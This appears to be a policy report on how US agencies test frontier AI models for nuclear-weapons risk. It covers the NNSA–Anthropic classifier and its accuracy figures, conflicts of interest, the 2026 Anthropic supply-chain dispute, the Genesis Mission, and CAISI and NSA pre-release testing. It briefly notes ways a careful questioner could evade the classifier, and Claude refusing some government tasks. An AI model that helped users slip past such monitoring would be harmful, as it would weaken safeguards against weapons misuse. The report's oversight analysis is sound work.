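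Because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect classified information, neither could give the other ideal test material. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the agency to generate a larger set, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the size of this set at more than 300 prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, sent the results to the NNSA to check, refined the system using the agency's comments and repeated the cycle.

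The NNSA supplied both the warning signs and the examples behind the test, so it was reviewing even more of its own work. If the agency's experts had left an unusual way of obtaining weapons material off the list, their example prompts would probably have left it out too, and the classifier would have appeared to work despite the omission.

Secrecy also limits the classifier in a way that better experts could not fix. If the NNSA told Anthropic that a harmless-looking question was a warning sign, that might reveal that the subject matters to bomb design, so the agency presumably had to leave out or blur the signs that only a weapons designer would recognize. The classifier is therefore likely to be better at catching people who ask openly about bombs than people who already know which harmless-looking detail they need.

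The NNSA's work on the classifier also gave it a small stake in the outcome. Anthropic hoped the project would be a blueprint for the industry and planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading AI companies. The NNSA would be reluctant to announce that a blueprint it helped create didn't work. This seems a weaker pressure than depending on a model for daily work, and the NNSA has strong reasons to want an effective safeguard. Still, the agency could have reduced both problems by asking cleared scientists who had seen neither the list nor the earlier prompts to write a new test, though nothing public suggests that it did.

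### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Anthropic called these results preliminary.

The three figures imply roughly how many of the test prompts were harmful. Since the classifier raised no false alarms, every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. These misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the whole test. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then 0.052 × *h* = 0.038, which gives *h* ≈ 0.73. In a test of about 300 prompts, that means about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about a dozen, and only about 80 harmless ones.

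Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still flag none of the 80 about one time in eleven. The uncertainty is probably greater than this suggests, because prompts generated from the same examples tend to resemble each other.

The headline accuracy of 96% also doesn't show how often a flag would be right in ordinary use. Almost three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, while nearly everyone who asks Claude about nuclear physics presumably has an innocent reason. If there were 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations and ten harmful ones, a classifier with a false alarm rate of 3% would flag 3,000 harmless conversations and nine or ten harmful ones. Even with a rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and only about one flag in eleven would be right.

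The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on real conversations. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. This further review makes false alarms less serious, but Anthropic has not published how often they occur. When the company announced the classifier, it was monitoring only a percentage of Claude's traffic.

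Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier works comes from its own red teamers. The classifier caught some of them testing Claude with deliberately worrying prompts, and they had not known it was running. This is more convincing than the synthetic test because they were not writing prompts to suit the classifier, although they were apparently not trying to evade it either. Axios illustrated the tool's purpose by contrasting a scientist asking about reactors with a spy seeking weapons secrets. A competent spy would try to sound like the scientist, perhaps over many short conversations, and a test made up of clear examples cannot measure how often that would succeed.

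Anthropic improved the classifier over several rounds of testing. If the published rates came from prompts similar to those used for the improvements, they probably overstate the classifier's accuracy. Developers usually guard against this by holding back some prompts until the final test, but Anthropic did not say whether it had done so.

### Whether Claude has anything to give away

A classifier labels conversations and cannot measure how much Claude would help someone build a weapon. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, criticized the project on this point in the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025). According to the AI Now Institute's summary, which has the same title, she considered Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training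 data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

If Khlaaf is right, Anthropic and the NNSA could take credit for preventing something that was never going to happen. If Claude didn't reveal a bomb design, the public couldn't tell whether the safeguards had worked or the model had nothing to reveal. Her argument resembles xAI's reason for not testing its models for nuclear risks, although xAI was defending its own practice and Khlaaf was criticizing Anthropic's.

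When Anthropic announced the classifier two months earlier, it presented the project as a way to monitor the risk that more capable models might give users dangerous technical knowledge. That reasoning makes sense if a strong model could work out government secrets from openly published physics. A classifier can also be useful when the model knows nothing secret, because someone who repeatedly asks how to build a bomb may be worth noticing even if the answers are poor.

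But these replies do not show that Claude can do anything dangerous now. The NNSA's red teamers are best placed to know, since they could compare its answers with the secret record, but they have published nothing. The public therefore cannot settle the question Khlaaf's criticism raises, which the tests should answer. Even a one-word rating from the agency, like the one Google published for Gemini 3 Pro, would help a little.

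### Two former NNSA administrators join Anthropic's council

On 27 August 2025, six days after announcing the classifier, Anthropic (2025) introduced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Two of its first members had run the NNSA. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty was administrator in the first Trump administration and left in 2020. Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia, was administrator under President Biden and led the agency when it began testing Claude in April 2024. She joined the council about seven months after the Biden administration ended. An undated Chicago Council on Global Affairs profile, *Jill Hruby*, also lists her as a member.

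Anthropic said the council would help it find national security applications, deepen its partnerships with government and support industry standards. The first two are close to sales, and the third is closer to safety. Anthropic also mixed sales and safety elsewhere in the announcement, where it listed the Livermore deployment, the NNSA safeguards work and an offer of Claude to all three branches of government for $1 as steps to speed up the adoption of AI.

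There is no public evidence that either woman affected a test. Both left the agency before joining the council, and people who have run a weapons agency might well persuade a company to take nuclear testing more seriously. The main risk to independence is that their successors, who oversee the testing of Claude, might see that Anthropic gives former administrators a respected position and prefer not to antagonize a possible future employer. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it pays the council's members, which would affect the strength of that incentive. Other companies also recruit former officials, so the same concern would apply to tests of their models.

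### The order of 27 February 2026

In early 2026, two days before the break, Euronews (2026) reported that Claude was running throughout the government's classified networks and at national nuclear laboratories. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, and now wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

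Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, cited a Washington Post account of how the dispute escalated. The two sides had been arguing about a hypothetical nuclear attack and whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an intercontinental missile headed for the United States. On 27 February, about an hour before a Pentagon deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out.

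On the same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. He said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Contractors run the weapons laboratories, and some of the firms behind those contractors are also large military suppliers. Taken literally, the statement could have forced those firms to choose between military contracts and Claude. Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, reported on 2 March that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude.

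The formal decision that followed on 3 March was narrower. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its own systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. A Livermore scientist working only for the Energy Department seems to fall outside that rule. But the laboratories also do some work for the Pentagon, and a manager might find it easier to ban Claude altogether than to track who was working on which project.

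The president's order covered the Energy Department. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement does not say that Livermore had lost or would lose access, and it does not mention the testing.

### What the courts did, and who got Claude back

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In the California case, which Anthropic won, Judge Rita Lin first issued a preliminary injunction. Federal workers at agencies such as the Department of Health and Human Services then regained access to Claude and their old conversations, according to TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access*. On 27 August 2026, the court ruled that the law covered sabotage or subversion by an adversary and did not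 extend to a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. The court also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

The company lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader law. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under that law without any bad motive, and that Anthropic had done so by training restrictions into Claude. Anthropic has challenged the decision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the California injunction and the Washington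 ruling both stand for now, so contractors must still keep Claude out of the Pentagon work that the surviving designation covers.

None of this establishes whether Livermore's 10,000 users ever lost Claude or got it back. A health department regained access, so an Energy Department laboratory plausibly could have too, but neither Livermore nor the NNSA appears to have said so. In June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic spying agency separate from the NNSA, had lost access to a powerful Claude model. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing The New York Times, reported that the White House chief of staff had personally approved further supply to the agency, which lacked enough of the newest chips to run rival models.

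The appeals court's reasoning could also weaken nuclear safeguards. Developers train their public models to refuse help with weapons, and the NNSA presumably approves, but the same refusals may hinder work at a weapons laboratory. The court counted it against Anthropic that Claude had declined some tasks the government wanted, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the company later resolved those problems. The case concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, so nobody knows how a court would treat a nuclear restriction. But the decision gives developers a new reason to remove refusals from the versions they sell to the government, which people with access to nuclear secrets would use.

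### What happened to the testing

The last clear sign of nuclear testing in Anthropic's publications is a section on radiological and nuclear risks listed on the contents page of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, published in early February 2026, just before the order. The section must be shorter than a page, since the next one starts on the same page, while the biological evaluations and results run to about twelve pages. The card also describes internal teams that assess biological risks, cyber risks and the automation of AI research, but mentions no nuclear team. This fits the company's earlier statement that it leaves nuclear testing to the NNSA.

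Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 followed in May, and its summary of formal risk evaluations does not mention nuclear weapons. The omission does not necessarily show that the president's order had ended the tests, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) suggests that the company had already left nuclear weapons out of its risk categories. The report, dated February, covers four categories of catastrophic risk: two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI models, and one concerns automated research. These match the categories in the latest version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when Anthropic will add safeguards. The order came on 27 February, a day before the month ended, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have changed its categories and written a report of about a hundred pages in that time.

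The nuclear category therefore seems to be missing because Anthropic changed its own priorities. Anthropic wrote that the report covers only its highest priorities and that other teams work on other dangers, so the NNSA may have continued its tests without the report mentioning them. The change still weakens the tests' effect, because if the NNSA now found that Claude could supply a secret step in weapons design, the finding would not fall under any of the four categories that the policy tracks. Anthropic might well act on it anyway, but outsiders would have no published threshold for judging its response.

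The available evidence does not show whether the NNSA kept testing Claude, stopped, or paused and later resumed. A pause in March seems fairly likely, because the president had told agencies to stop working with the technology and testing a model requires running it. The later injunction would have made it easier to resume. At least one part of the government, the Commerce Department, did examine a Claude model during the dispute. It restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June over cybersecurity concerns, and said it had worked with Anthropic to analyse Fable 5 before lifting the restrictions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

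### Whether a quarrel over buying a model can end the testing of it

Either side could probably end the testing in practice, since Anthropic calls its work with the Energy Department's nuclear experts voluntary. The government could treat a test as another use of a banned product. The company could stop supplying the unrestricted versions and technical help that a thorough test requires. Anthropic had some reason to keep cooperating in 2026, because its work on nuclear safety was good evidence that it did not threaten national security. A company with less need for such evidence might have stopped.

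The government's reasons for not buying Claude are poor reasons for not testing it. A supply-chain rule protects an agency from relying on a product that the supplier might alter or restrict, but a tester does not rely on the product in that way. Officials who distrust a developer have more reason to find out what its models can do, because the public still uses them. TechRadar noted that millions of people were still signing up for Claude during the dispute. A ban on government use would not protect anyone if the model could help build a weapon.

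Even if the testing continued, the dispute made its results harder to trust. A federal judge had found that the administration used a national security designation to punish Anthropic for speaking out. The appeals court later upheld a separate designation, so the legal question remains open. If the NNSA had announced in the summer of 2026 that Claude posed a serious nuclear risk but kept the evidence secret, Anthropic's supporters would have suspected another act of retaliation. The agency's scientists could not have shown them the model's answers behind the finding, so people might not have believed it even if it was correct.

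The order also changed the laboratories' possible conflicts of interest. If Livermore did stop using Claude, it had less to lose by criticizing Anthropic, so its scientists should have become more independent of that company. Its staff would also have relied more on other suppliers, such as OpenAI, whose chief executive said shortly after the order that his company would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. A laboratory with only one supplier left has more reason to avoid offending that supplier, and perhaps less reason to be fair to the competitor it lost.

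The February order could have avoided some of this with a one-sentence exception for safety tests. The White House reportedly let the NSA keep a Claude model because the agency needed it, so officials could make exceptions. An exception for safety tests would have been easier to justify, since it would not have required the government to depend on Claude. Reports of the order mention no exception for safety tests, and the NNSA did not say that it had asked for one.

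## The Genesis Mission: the Energy Department as partner of the companies whose models it tests

Ten weeks before President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, the Department of Energy named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among its partners in the Genesis Mission, a programme it leads to speed up scientific research with AI. Until then, the weapons laboratories had mostly adopted frontier models through separate arrangements with each developer. The mission made cooperation with AI developers a goal of the whole department, which also includes the agency that tests some of their models for nuclear risks.

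### What the executive order set up

President Trump launched the mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the secretary of energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, AI models, scientific data and automated laboratories. The secretary had 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem of national importance. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission.

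The order does not name the NNSA, but it affects the agency because the platform draws on the department's national laboratories, including the three weapons laboratories, and because the mission's resources include "national security sites". The NNSA therefore has to take part, though the order does not specify its tasks. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) described the agency's focus as classified AI development, data management and advanced model capabilities, and did not include testing commercial models for nuclear risks.

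The secretary must set clear intellectual property policies covering ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialization, including for innovations from AI-directed experiments. The order does not settle who should own those innovations. Ownership could affect the tests, because a laboratory that shared royalties with a developer would have a financial interest in the success of the developer's model.

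The security provisions are more detailed. The platform must meet federal standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, and outside collaborators must pass the "highest standards of vetting" to get access. This vetting should keep spies and careless partners away from the laboratories' data, but it would not show whether laboratory staff had become too attached to a partner's product to judge it fairly.

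The order contains nothing on conflicts of interest, or on testing partners' models for dangerous abilities. It requires partnerships to "maximize public benefit" but doesn't assign anyone to look for conflicts. The omission is less serious because the department must carry out the order within existing law, including the ordinary conflict-of-interest rules. The secretary must send the president a yearly report on the mission's scientific results, prototypes and partnership outcomes, but the report need not cover the risks from partners' models. LawAI, a research organization that studies AI and the law, saw the order as a timely opportunity to modernize the oversight of research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

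The mission's best-known goal is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". This goal is not in the order either. McKenzie (2025), a reporter for the American Institute of Physics, quoted it from a department press release. A year later, Zhang (2026) described the mission in much the same terms in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

### What the memoranda commit anyone to

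The Department of Energy announced its first partners on 18 December 2025. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, alongside chipmakers, cloud companies and consultancies. Each had signed a memorandum of understanding, which is a written statement of intent to cooperate, not a contract for services. The signatories had either responded to a request for information or already had a relevant project with the department and its laboratories, so their inclusion does not mean that officials had compared the companies' models and judged them the best or the safest.

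The department does not appear to have published the memoranda, and they were not all the same. The chief executive of Radical AI, a start-up with a robotic laboratory, said in FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* that his company "went back and forth" to adapt the memorandum to its expertise. OpenAI described its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and coordinating work, with specific projects left to later agreements.

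Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership that could affect all 17 of the department's national laboratories. It said only that it "seeks to provide" researchers with Claude and a team of engineers, who could build AI agents (systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves) and connect Claude to scientific instruments. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a price, quantity or deadline in its announcement, and neither promised to submit new models for nuclear testing.

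On this evidence, the memoranda do not oblige the companies to supply anything or the department to buy anything. They could still affect people's judgment, because what the department hopes to gain depends on the developer's goodwill. A laboratory with a binding contract can hold a developer to it after an unwelcome test result, but under a memorandum the developer can let the talks lapse. The developer also has a reason to stay on good terms, because it has yet to win the contracts it wants.

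As in earlier announcements, both companies listed their safety work with the department alongside deployments of their models. Also on 18 December, OpenAI argued in recommendations to the White House that access to frontier models is essential to faster discovery. If the department and one of the companies disagreed over a test result, they would now do so as members of a partnership that the secretary of energy had helped to launch at the White House.

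### Who gives what to the consortium

In February 2026 the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to organize its partners. RTI International, a research institute, runs it through an intermediary called TechWerx, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). One of the consortium's working groups works on developing and validating AI models. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships* described the aim as ensuring "model validation and reliability". This probably means checking whether a model gets the science right, rather than whether it could help someone build a bomb. Still, companies and laboratories will decide together what counts as a good test of a model.

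By July, the consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The weapons laboratories therefore belong to the body that collects the developers' contributions. By then, members had committed more than $800 million in computing, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. The department did not break this total down by company.

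A much larger set of pledges followed on 8 October, when eleven companies promised a combined $2.4 billion. The table combines the October figures from MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* with July pledges from Google and IBM. Host (2026) reported Google's pledge in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, and GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* reported IBM's. It is unclear whether the October total includes any of the July commitments.

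| Company | Announced in 2026 | Pledge | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | July | $40 million | AI tokens (the units of text by which developers meter use of a model) and cloud credits |
| IBM | July | Up to $50 million over five years | Access to quantum computing |
| Nvidia | October | $1 billion | AI tools and computing |
| AMD | October | $500 million | AI tools and computing |
| OpenAI | October | $200 million | AI tools and computing |
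| Anthropic, Google | October | $150 million each | AI tools and computing |
| AMP, Emerald AI | October | $100 million each | AI tools and computing |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | October | $50 million each | AI tools and computing |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together account for $500 million of the October pledges, about a fifth of the total. They offered computing and access to their products, not money. The July commitments included some direct funding, but the department did not say who provided it. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* pointed out that the White House did not say what period the credits covered, how they would be divided among agencies or how they were valued. If the companies valued the credits at their normal prices, the pledges probably cost them less than the stated amounts.

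Credits also tie a laboratory to a developer. A scientist with a cash grant can buy whichever model works best, but one with free OpenAI credits has good reason to build software around OpenAI's models. When the credits run out, the laboratory must either pay to keep using those models or rework the software for another developer's. Federal rules on gifts and joint research affect which contributions a laboratory can accept.

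Some companies expect the contributions to lead to sales. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, told Host that there is an investment and an opportunity cost, "and then the revenue will flow". Sengupta does not work for an AI developer, but his description fits the memoranda, which leave any paid work for later.

The mission also pays for research. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that large teams had to include a private partner to apply for a share of $293 million. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) gives the first year's total as 297 projects. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of them, on subjects such as fusion and nuclear fuel (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). Gil has disputed reports that his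 office is diverting other research money to the mission. If those reports are right, the laboratories' scientists have even more reason to attach their work to it.

### The weapons side of the mission

Brandon Williams, the NNSA's administrator, described his part in the mission at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) event in Washington on 30 June 2026. FedScoop reported that he said his job was "to run the dark side of that" while Gil and others worked to get industry involved. He seems to have meant the secret side, because he then talked about protecting the agency's assets while "always keeping pace" with the best tools in industry.

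Williams said the NNSA had been the world's main customer for high-performance computing for 30 years because it needed to model thermonuclear explosions. But he compared AI to a river in which companies travel in the middle, where the current is fastest, while organizations that set up silos drift towards the bank. This is reasonable advice about buying computers, but a testing team should be something of a silo, with its own staff and enough time to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Williams was not discussing safety tests and did not suggest hurrying them.

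At the time of the event, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service for secret restricted data, set up with AWS. An agency spokesperson told FedScoop that no other cloud was authorized agency-wide to process this type of data. The service will connect the NNSA's laboratories, plants and production sites and host its first Genesis work, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*. AWS said the same day that it had committed up to $100 million in cloud credits to programmes for energy research and defence.

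The NNSA was already paying AWS for related work. In January, FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* reported that the agency's weapons activities office was funding a $10 million project to try out AI in a classified cloud. AWS distributes other companies' models, including Claude, but neither it nor the NNSA appears to have said whether a frontier model will run there. If one does, weapons staff across the country could use it with secret data, as researchers can on Venado. This might also help testing, since cleared experts at different sites could check a model's answers against restricted data.

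The NNSA's first showpiece for the mission was Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle. NNSA (2026) announced in June that the three weapons laboratories and the agency's Kansas City site had worked on it together, using AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. In May, the team dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet in two tests at an army proving ground in Utah. The agency claimed that the work was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing, but its announcement did not give the costs or details of the comparison.

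The agency also did not say which AI it used. The design work ran on Venado and another supercomputer, El Capitan, so OpenAI's o3 may have contributed. But the AI could equally have been a surrogate model of the physics, and 3D printing may explain much of the saving. Aires Tide is therefore weak evidence that the NNSA depends on frontier models for design work.

The role of such models is clearer in a task the mission took on in July. That month it grew from a department programme into what the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) called a whole-of-government initiative. According to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), one of the new challenges was to speed up the design of weapons components with "agentic workflows", in which AI agents do some of the work. GovConWire reported that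 the Pentagon and the NNSA are responsible for shortening weapons design timelines.

A model that could do this well might have some of the abilities that testers look for in a nuclear risk evaluation. A high score would be a warning to the NNSA's counterterrorism staff, but it might also give the agency's weapons designers a reason to obtain the model.

The mission could also weaken one of the main arguments that models are safe. Khlaaf and xAI both suggested that a model has little to reveal if it never had access to nuclear secrets. Slides about the mission from Idaho National Laboratory describe a team that prepares data from the department and the NNSA for use in the platform. If anyone trained a model on classified weapons data, that argument would not apply to it, and the agency would be judging a model its own data had helped produce. The order requires partners to follow the rules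 on classified information, and nothing public suggests that a commercial developer has received such data. The slides also list nuclear security and non-proliferation among the mission's uses of AI, so some of its resources could go towards better tests.

### What an adverse verdict would now cost

If the Los Alamos agreement were the only arrangement, the main consequence for the government of an alarming nuclear finding about OpenAI's next model would be a delay at the weapons laboratories. With the Genesis Mission, projects at any of the 17 national laboratories might also be waiting for the model, OpenAI's credits could lose some of their value, and the department would have to explain why a partner's product was dangerous. The testers' finding would go up the chain of command to the NNSA's administrator, who runs the weapons side of the mission, and then to the secretary of energy,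 whom the president made responsible for carrying out the mission. Both would have an interest in the partnership's success.

The goal of doubling scientific productivity may add to the pressure. Productivity in science is hard to measure, so officials are likely to judge progress partly by counting partners, pledges and projects. An unfavorable verdict on a partner's model could reduce those counts immediately, and preventing a nuclear attack would not increase them.

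But a national target probably has little influence on a scientist grading a model's answers. She may care much more about losing a tool she uses every day than about a department-wide programme. The mission is more likely to influence her managers, who decide the tests' funding and timing and what the agency says about them. Outsiders could check some of this, because a testing budget and a list of tested models need not reveal weapons secrets.

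The department also has a reason to be strict, because the mission would suffer far more if a partner's model helped someone build a nuclear weapon than if a release were delayed. But this danger is remote and uncertain, while a delay would disappoint partners at once. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reported that Gil acknowledged widespread concern about the risks of rapidly scaling AI, but believed that progress in fusion or quantum computing would win over detractors. Such progress would be a good argument for using AI in science, but it would not show whether a particular model could help someone build a bomb.

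### Whether many partners reduce the dependence

The Department of Energy could reply that it does not depend on any one developer, so a tester could harshly criticize one company without endangering the mission. By June 2026, the department listed more than 60 partner organizations. The previous December, it had promised that any products for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", which suggests that they should not rely on one supplier's technology.

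Anthropic's experience gives this reply some support. The company was missing from the June list, a few months after the president's order against it. The Department of Energy gave no reason on the page, and by August the list had disappeared from its site. The mission kept growing in the meantime, so it could apparently manage with less help from one frontier developer. Anthropic was among the contributors again in October, about two weeks after a court upheld one of the Pentagon's designations against the company.

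Few of the partners could replace a frontier developer. Most make chips, materials, instruments or specialized software, or provide other services. Of the 24 original signatories, only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were clearly leading developers of frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon also build models, but Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, so neither is a fully separate alternative. The June list included all four leading developers except Anthropic.

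The promise of architecture-agnostic products may not help much either. The department did not define the term in its announcement. In computing, "architecture" often refers to the design of chips, so the promise may reduce dependence on Nvidia more than on OpenAI. Switching models also takes effort, even when the software works with several. If Anthropic's engineers built agents for a laboratory's instruments, the laboratory's scientists would have to check how those agents behaved with a different model before trusting them.

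An open model would give the laboratories more protection, because a laboratory with its own copy could keep using it after a disagreement with the developer, as Los Alamos could with o3. Hansen's *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission* reported in May that the start-up Reflection AI had signed a memorandum to provide an open-source AI platform for all 17 national laboratories. The laboratories' scientists would still want a closed model if it were better. Testing before release would matter more for an open model, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

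Having several suppliers helps most when a problem affects only one of them. If Claude had a weak nuclear safeguard and OpenAI's models had a strong one, the department could report the weakness and have its scientists use OpenAI's models instead. Switching would help less if the problem were a dangerous capability, because the leading developers often reach similar levels of ability within months of one another. If one model could work out a secret step in weapons design, its rivals might soon be able to do the same, and a threshold strict enough to delay the first model would then delay the others.

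The department might still let its own scientists use such a model on a classified machine, where fewer people could misuse it, while the developer withheld it from the public. An adverse verdict would then do less harm to the weapons laboratories. This arrangement would be less help to the many Genesis projects that do unclassified work, and little help to the developer, which presumably earns far more from its other customers than from the laboratories.

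## Federal pre-release testing in 2026, and proposals for who should examine models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rather than the Department of Energy, runs the government's main programme for testing frontier models before release. CAISI is a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It does not study warheads, so it has less reason than the weapons laboratories to want a developer's next model. It also has no nuclear secrets of its own to compare with a model's answers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second process, centred on the National Security Agency (NSA), for models that are unusually good at hacking.

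### CAISI's agreements and task force

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

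The agreements let government staff examine a model before and after its release. Developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, which makes it easier for testers to draw out the model's capabilities. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This could matter most for xAI, which had said it did no nuclear-related testing of its models.

Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they advise CAISI through a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists the Energy Department among the task force's members. The article calls the task force new, but NIST wrote that evaluators "regularly" gave feedback through it, which suggests it was already operating. The department's membership is good evidence that it has some part in pre-release testing, but weaker evidence that the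 NNSA, which is only one part of the department, does.

Nuclear testing could fit well into this arrangement. CAISI would get an unrestricted model from the developer, and cleared NNSA experts would test it on a classified network. CAISI would also negotiate access and dates with the developer. The scientists grading the answers would then have less need to keep the company's goodwill, though their colleagues would still be waiting to use the model.

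It is unclear whether the federal pre-release tests cover nuclear risks. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the tests were to focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's announcement refers more broadly to national security risks, which could include nuclear ones. The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The second process arose from alarm about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to approved partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Roughly 50 partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to R&D World (2026). President Trump called off signing an earlier order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order he signed on 2 June gave the government up to 30 days with a model before its release to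 other partners, down from 90.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while it is still working on the model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access and help it choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

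Each step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence or approval before release. The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, who may have it for some time before the public does. Government testers might therefore have the model for more than a month before its public release, but they might have it for much less, because 30 days is the maximum for the period before the partners get it.

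The NNSA's nuclear testing of Claude took about a year, so a month is short for similar work. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. At that pace, a developer would release about seven models during a year of testing. The agency could presumably repeat an existing set of questions much faster, but that would be more likely to miss an ability that only the new model has.

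The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, listed three ways the process could leave gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provides no new funding and leaves agencies' roles in developing the benchmark unclear.

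The main limitation for nuclear weapons is that the threshold counts only cyber ability. A model that could work out a secret step in bomb design would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. This may rarely matter for general-purpose models, since the ones that write the best attack software are often also the best at physics. It matters more for specialized models. R&D World mentions GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI restricted over biosecurity concerns. A comparable model for nuclear engineering might score poorly on a hacking benchmark and still warrant testing for nuclear weapons risks.

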